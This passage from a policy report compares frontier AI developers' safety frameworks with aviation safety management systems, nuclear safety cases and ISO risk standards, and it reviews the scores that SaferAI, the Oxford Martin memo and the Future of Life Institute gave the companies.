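Aviation's calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. The FAA's definition of the outside events that a manufacturer must consider includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, which aviation deals with mainly through security rules. Even a perfect AI version of 25.1309 would therefore leave out people who use a model to make weapons, though it might cover a model that misbehaves by accident.

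Nancy Leveson, a software engineer quoted by the National Academies, argues that nobody can judge whether software is safe without considering the context of its use. Aircraft software has a known context, but a general-purpose model gets a new one every time another company builds it into a product. The model's developer can therefore certify it for, at most, the contexts the developer has thought of.

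### What an SMS achieves by itself

If AI developers have few technical rules beneath their frameworks, safety depends more on the frameworks, so it matters how much a management system achieves without such rules.

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles. Only 37 of them measured how an SMS, or part of one, affected safety. Of those, 23 were about injuries at work and 14 were about systems for preventing rare catastrophes. Only two of the 14 were in aviation.

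The 37 studies were of low quality. Only one was a randomised trial, and it didn't measure safety outcomes. Eighteen relied entirely on people's reports about their own organisations. A manager who feels positive about the company may rate both its SMS and its safety highly, which would produce a correlation between the two even if the SMS had no effect.

Among the 19 studies with objective measurements, two, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly fewer accidents at companies with a certified SMS. Only four of the 19 studied high-hazard industries. One found that European sites' scores on a standard safety management audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. Another, from the United States, found no real relationship between a site's everyday safety record and its major accidents.

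Thomas concluded that a well-implemented SMS is associated with better safety, but the studies disagreed about which parts mattered. The benefit might come from the effort a company puts into the whole system. Thomas also warned that adding components could spread that effort too thinly. Darby (2013) asked in the Flight Safety Foundation's *SMS Under the Microscope* whether people had "oversold" the idea.

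These results are weak evidence for an SMS, but they aren't strong evidence against one. Major accidents are so rare that most airlines would have none over several years, with or without an SMS. Thomas also pointed out that some measures don't need a trial, and that nobody has run one on parachutes. To prevent an accident from happening again, a company has to find out what caused it.

The review dates from 2012, when many safety management systems were new, but more recent experience is also mixed. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, which was still in progress in mid-2026, began after several investigations found significant problems in how operators used these systems.

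In January 2023 two sightseeing helicopters from the same company collided on Australia's Gold Coast, killing four people. The company had recently reopened a landing pad and had put the reopening through its change management process, so an auditor checking the records would have found a completed review. But according to *Approach to SMS in AO-2023-001* (Ayre, 2025), the process did not consider the company's existing scenic flights, so nobody formally examined the point where the flight paths conflicted.

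Airlines and chemical plants have to follow technical rules as well as run an SMS, so studies of them can show, at best, what a management system adds to those rules. An AI developer is closer to having a management system without such rules, and these studies can't show what a system achieves in that position.

### Does a management system need technical minimums?

A management system without technical minimums can pass every audit while leaving people in danger. A developer could, for example, set its biology tier so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. If it tested every model on schedule, trained its staff, named the responsible executives and kept perfect records, auditors would still confirm that everyone followed the framework. The AI Office could object that the tier is inappropriate, but it would have to argue this without a fixed standard, whereas an aviation inspector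 can cite the one-in-a-billion limit.

One reply is that some dangerous industries manage with few fixed rules because they rely on safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets the goal. The operator chooses how to meet it and argues, with evidence, that its system is safe for a particular use. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

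This suits AI in one important way, because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which tests or safeguards will work. A signatory's Model Report already contains something similar.

But the industries that use safety cases do have minimum requirements. A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, and the regulator publishes numerical targets. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Unlike the AI Office, the regulator also examines the safety case before work goes ahead.

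Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but in the official review the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and left many of the hazards it identified unresolved.

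Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases for frontier AI could go the same way. They think AI researchers mostly write them about finished models, arguing that a model is safe to deploy because testing found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for distorting how developers think, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

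Another argument against minimums is that early rules could make poor tests hard to replace. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that finding the most effective safety methods is still "an evolving challenge". A compulsory test could soon become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models, or companies could train their models to pass it. Aviation has had poor tests too. The 767 passed a reverser test that bore little resemblance to the accident.

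This is a good argument against writing one particular biology test into law, but a much weaker one against rules that don't measure a model's abilities. A regulator could require companies to run hacking tests on networks with no route to the internet, or to apply their weapons filters to every channel through which people can use a model. The first rule addresses the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents, and the second addresses the gap in its filters for contractors' chats. Neither would go out of date when models improve. Like the rules for emergency slides, they require a specific feature and don't depend on estimating a probability.

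The FAA also writes special criteria for individual aircraft or engines whose designs nobody anticipated. The National Academies describe this for the AW609, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. One proposed criterion requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the remaining control is "adequate" at every stage of this transition. "Adequate" is as vague as the Code's "appropriate", but the manufacturer must convince the FAA that it has met the criterion before the aircraft can be certified.

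## What do comparisons with risk-management standards find missing?

Inspectors can compare an airline's SMS with Annex 19 and an aircraft with CS-25. Frontier AI has no such text, so researchers have judged developers' frameworks against general risk-management standards or benchmarks they built themselves. None used Annex 19, but most of the gaps they found correspond to one of the twelve SMS elements.

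### The benchmarks

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is guidance on managing risk in any kind of organisation. An organisation following it sets criteria for judging risks, identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria and treats those that need it. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. Two more standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971 for medical devices, come from product safety.

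*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares these four standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but gives no scores. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, because that standard covers how a company runs all its processes. An SMS is also a management system, so the memo is little help on subjects such as staff training.

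SaferAI, a French non-profit, built its own benchmark in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a 2005 review that found five steps common to risk management in most industries. It rearranges them into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Governance is a separate part because AI has so little regulation.

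The second part is the most demanding. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably expressed as a yearly probability of a stated harm. It then chooses a measure of the danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measure of its safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. Fixing any two of these determines the third.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a 1 per cent chance a year that its model enables a major cyberattack, and that experts estimate a 10 per cent chance for a model with a certain test score and no safeguards. The safeguards then have to stop nine attacks in ten. If the best available safeguards stop only half, the company can't release any model that would create more than a 2 per cent chance without them. In the thrust reverser calculation, the one-in-a-billion limit and the valve's failure rate likewise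 determined how often mechanics had to check the lock.

The estimates would have to come largely from experts. For example, a company could ask them which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Doubts about whether experts can put numbers on AI risks apply to this step too. Campos and colleagues accept that full quantification will take time, and would let companies describe the harm in words for now, as long as they give it a probability.

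Compared with this model, company policies in early 2025 lacked a defined risk tolerance, quantitative risk assessment and a systematic search for risks. Campos and colleagues also noted that the companies hardly referred to existing work on risk management. They argue that regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, turned the four parts into 65 criteria and applied them to the twelve frameworks that METR had counted. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it, and they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, giving "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". The four parts count equally towards the total,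 but within each part the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Amazon and Microsoft scored 18 each, NVIDIA and xAI 16 each, Magic 11 and Naver 10. Cohere scored lowest with 8.

| Part | Median | Highest company | Best answers of all twelve combined |
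|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring passage for each criterion. The study's summary gives the total as 51 per cent, but its detailed results give 54. The lower figure seems to come from mistakenly using OpenAI's 28 per cent for risk analysis instead of the combined 39.

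The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. Some also did well on protecting models from theft, which Amazon described in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. They did worst at looking for unknown risks, where nine scored zero and none scored above 10 per cent. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

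All twelve also scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Seven of them accepted a similar duty by signing the Code, which bars signatories from controlling their evaluators' conclusions. A signatory's low score can therefore mean that its commitment is in another document.

Some companies with low total scores did best on individual criteria. Cohere scored highest for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI the leading developers, but other companies had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may be able to learn from them. The researchers also raise the possibility that a company with less capable models can promise more because it's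 less likely to have to act on the promise.

The gap between the median score and the combined best was 55 points in governance but only 22 in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt audit committees and risk officers from banks or airlines now, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. That seems right for audit but less convincing for risk tolerance, because a company can state how much harm it would accept before it can measure the danger precisely.

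### The missing limit on risk

Ziosi and colleagues attributed the trouble with risk tolerance to the definition of "risk". ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a company could count a lawsuit as a risk. ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to ICAO's definition. Most developers don't say which definition they use. OpenAI refers to marginal risk, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* counts six companies that measure marginal risk against competitors' models.

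The Oxford group also found that companies seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most open, saying that it had modelled its safety levels loosely on the US levels for handling dangerous germs. Outsiders can't tell whether a "High" rating in biology means the same risk as a "High" in hacking, whereas ICAO's matrix, though crude, rates every hazard on the same two scales, severity and likelihood. The companies also don't explain how they translate a test result into severity and likelihood, or how they combine several tests that disagree.

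The SaferAI study scores frameworks partly on whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept in every area the framework covers, and a definition in words, such as a scenario, is enough.

- **Meta, 75 per cent.** Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area, including widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale.
- **xAI, 50 per cent.** xAI gives figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control.
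- **Google DeepMind, 10 per cent.** It ties its critical levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. For misaligned models it declines to set a limit at all, because it considers those levels exploratory.

Meta's list describes harms but gives no probabilities, so it does not show how much risk Meta accepts. Campos and colleagues, whose model the criterion comes from, want a tolerance to include a probability even when the harm is a scenario, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A stricter reader could therefore mark Meta down, perhaps to 25.

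A more generous reader could raise Google DeepMind's score. The company treats a risk as acceptable if a model reaches none of its capability levels, which is a kind of limit, though on capability. That might also earn 25, which would close a 65-point gap between the two companies.

Judging by the published sub-scores, this criterion makes up about a quarter of the mark for setting a tolerance, so the stricter reading would lower Meta's mark there by about 12 points and its total by at most three. Meta is only one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so the reading of a single disputed passage could reverse their order.

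The same thing happens with safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10 per cent for measurable safeguard thresholds, although xAI's rule that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests looks like such a threshold. They may have treated the rule as a measure of the model rather than of its safeguards.

A signatory could also score badly on risk tolerance in the SaferAI benchmark and still comply with the Code, which requires no stated limit on harm. The benchmark is stricter than the Code on this point, and closer to aviation.

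### Had companies already done what the Code asks?

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, Lily Stelling and another group of researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for evidence that they were already doing what the third draft would require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The researchers did not present these matches as evidence of legal compliance, and the final Code differs from the draft.

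The mapping study's result looks much better than the later study's median of 18 per cent, but its test was easier. It counted any relevant passage in a framework or a model card (a published description of one model). The later study looked only at frameworks and scored how firm and detailed each promise was. Together, the studies suggest that most of the practices in the Code exist somewhere in the industry, but that no company has written most of them into its own policy.

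### Changes since the first scores

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both received lower scores as a result. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside testers would attack its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted publications. xAI also dropped the draft's capability thresholds for cyberattacks, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded.

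Google DeepMind presented the September 2025 version of its framework as sharpening its definitions, but Stelling and colleagues thought several had become vaguer. For AI that speeds up AI research, the previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating". The new one compares progress only with "historical rates". Version 3.1, from April 2026, came too late for the study, as did Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its own policy, so the study's highest score belongs to an Anthropic policy that is no longer in force.

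A later regrading covers part of this gap. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of independent experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Safety frameworks are one of the index's six subjects. The index uses SaferAI's four parts for this subject, but the panel decides the grades. The December grades come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

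| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and the index's first recommendation to the company is to restore that promise. A framework can evidently earn a better grade by adding detail even as its central promise gets weaker. The grades don't show how the panel balanced the added detail against the weaker promise, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each part.

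The lowest grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published no framework, yet two of them got a D- and the third an F. The Future of Life Institute attributes such ratings largely to Chinese regulation, so the grades partly reflect a country's laws. Mistral, a French company, has signed the Code. If any of its models carries systemic risk, it must submit a framework to the AI Office, but that framework may never be made public.

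SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026 too. Its older ratings are risky to compare with one another. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) shows Meta's rating rising from 14 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in July 2025. But the 2024 ratings also drew on model cards and research papers, which SaferAI later excluded, so some of the increase may come from the change in method.

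### The findings beside an SMS

The studies agree most closely on risk management and differ more on who is responsible for it.

| SMS element | Campos and colleagues, early 2025 | Ziosi and colleagues, five frameworks | Stelling and colleagues, twelve frameworks | Future of Life Institute, nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Not systematic | Mostly a list fixed in advance; Meta goes further | Nobody above 10% for finding unknown risks | Credits Meta and Google DeepMind with progress |
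| Risk assessment | No defined tolerance | Tests not linked to severity and likelihood | Nobody reaches 25% for setting a tolerance | Thresholds still hard to measure |
| Accountability | Not assessed | Roles usually assigned, resources unclear | Only Anthropic has a clear risk officer | Decision authority unclear at some companies |
| Monitoring and audit | Not assessed | Outside testing present, but on varying terms | Seven of twelve score 0% for internal audit | Some lack genuinely independent audits |
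| Continual improvement | Not assessed | Companies plan updates but don't show how they ensure improvement | Two newer versions less specific than the old | Four companies have weakened promises to pause |

The Oxford group considered accountability covered if a framework assigned it to a person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a particular person owns each risk, and found that only Microsoft clearly designates such owners. Aviation safety management considers both whether accountability is assigned and whether each risk has an owner.

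SaferAI may score audits more harshly than an aviation inspector would. It gave OpenAI zero for internal audit and 50 per cent for external audit. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI's framework calls for third-party auditors to check its security controls regularly. Airlines may use outside auditors, so an inspector wouldn't object to the lack of an internal audit department, but would object that the audits cover only the framework's security controls.

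NVIDIA's framework most resembles an SMS, but it is one of the low scorers. NVIDIA keeps a repository of possible hazards, scores risks by likelihood, severity and how easily people can observe them, interviews engineers about early warning signs, and promises regular safety drills. The framework scored 75 per cent for risk tracking, emergency procedures and risk culture, but only 16 per cent overall, largely because it is vague about thresholds and safeguards for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen.

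The studies barely cover some SMS elements. No heading in the SaferAI study covers a review before a company reorganises its staff. The study does score protection for employees who report breaches, and Anthropic and G42 got 90 per cent, but protecting whistleblowers is different from having a "just culture", which concerns how a company treats people who make honest mistakes. A developer could match the best-scoring company on every criterion and still have no rule for how to treat an engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet.

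### How much the scores can bear

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share people and material. Siméon Campos of SaferAI led the work on the benchmark and co-wrote the Oxford memo with 22 others. SaferAI staff then scored companies against that benchmark, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. SaferAI discloses that it also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The findings may still be right, and anyone can check the published quotations. But if the benchmark's criteria are wrong, several of the studies will share the mistake.

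The weights are also judgments, and they affect the ranking. If governance had no weight, OpenAI would lead with 33 per cent, Anthropic would drop to 29, and Meta and Google DeepMind would pass G42. But every company would score below 50 per cent under any weighting, because none reached 50 per cent in any of the four parts.

AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gave them almost the same score. AI Lab Watch considers what companies do as well as what their frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, because those are the formal commitments. Under their criteria, a company with careful staff and a short policy can therefore score worse than a careless one with a long policy. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even if it is set too high to catch any risks.

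It is still fair to judge a framework's wording if people use it to hold a company to account. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. These fines are another possible explanation for the low scores, since a lawyer may well advise a company to write that it "may" do something its engineers already do every time.

### What companies reply, and what the standards lack

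Few companies have responded directly to the scores. When SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told The Guardian that they did not take all its safety efforts into account. Any study of published texts will miss unpublished work, but the company could resolve the objection by publishing more. Five companies, including Google DeepMind, answered the institute's questionnaire for the 2026 index.

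Another reply, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, is that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum made this argument in 2025. Stelling and colleagues partly accept the case for flexibility. They write that vague and changing language may be appropriate if a framework is mainly a way for a company to learn. Such language becomes a problem when regulators treat the document as a promise, as the EU and California now do.

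The strongest reply is that the standards would leave out much of what matters in frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies had developed practices that general risk standards rarely or never mention, including quick tests that trigger a deeper evaluation, filters against misuse, staged release, and having outsiders try to break the safeguards. Some companies test a model with the tools customers are likely to give it. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and its AI standards either predate general-purpose models or took little account of them.

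The Oxford group would combine the companies' frameworks with risk-management standards. Companies would keep their thresholds and tests but have to explain each threshold in terms of severity and likelihood. An auditor using ISO 31000 could then ask why a company set its biology threshold where it did, but would still need the company's tests to find out whether a model had crossed it.
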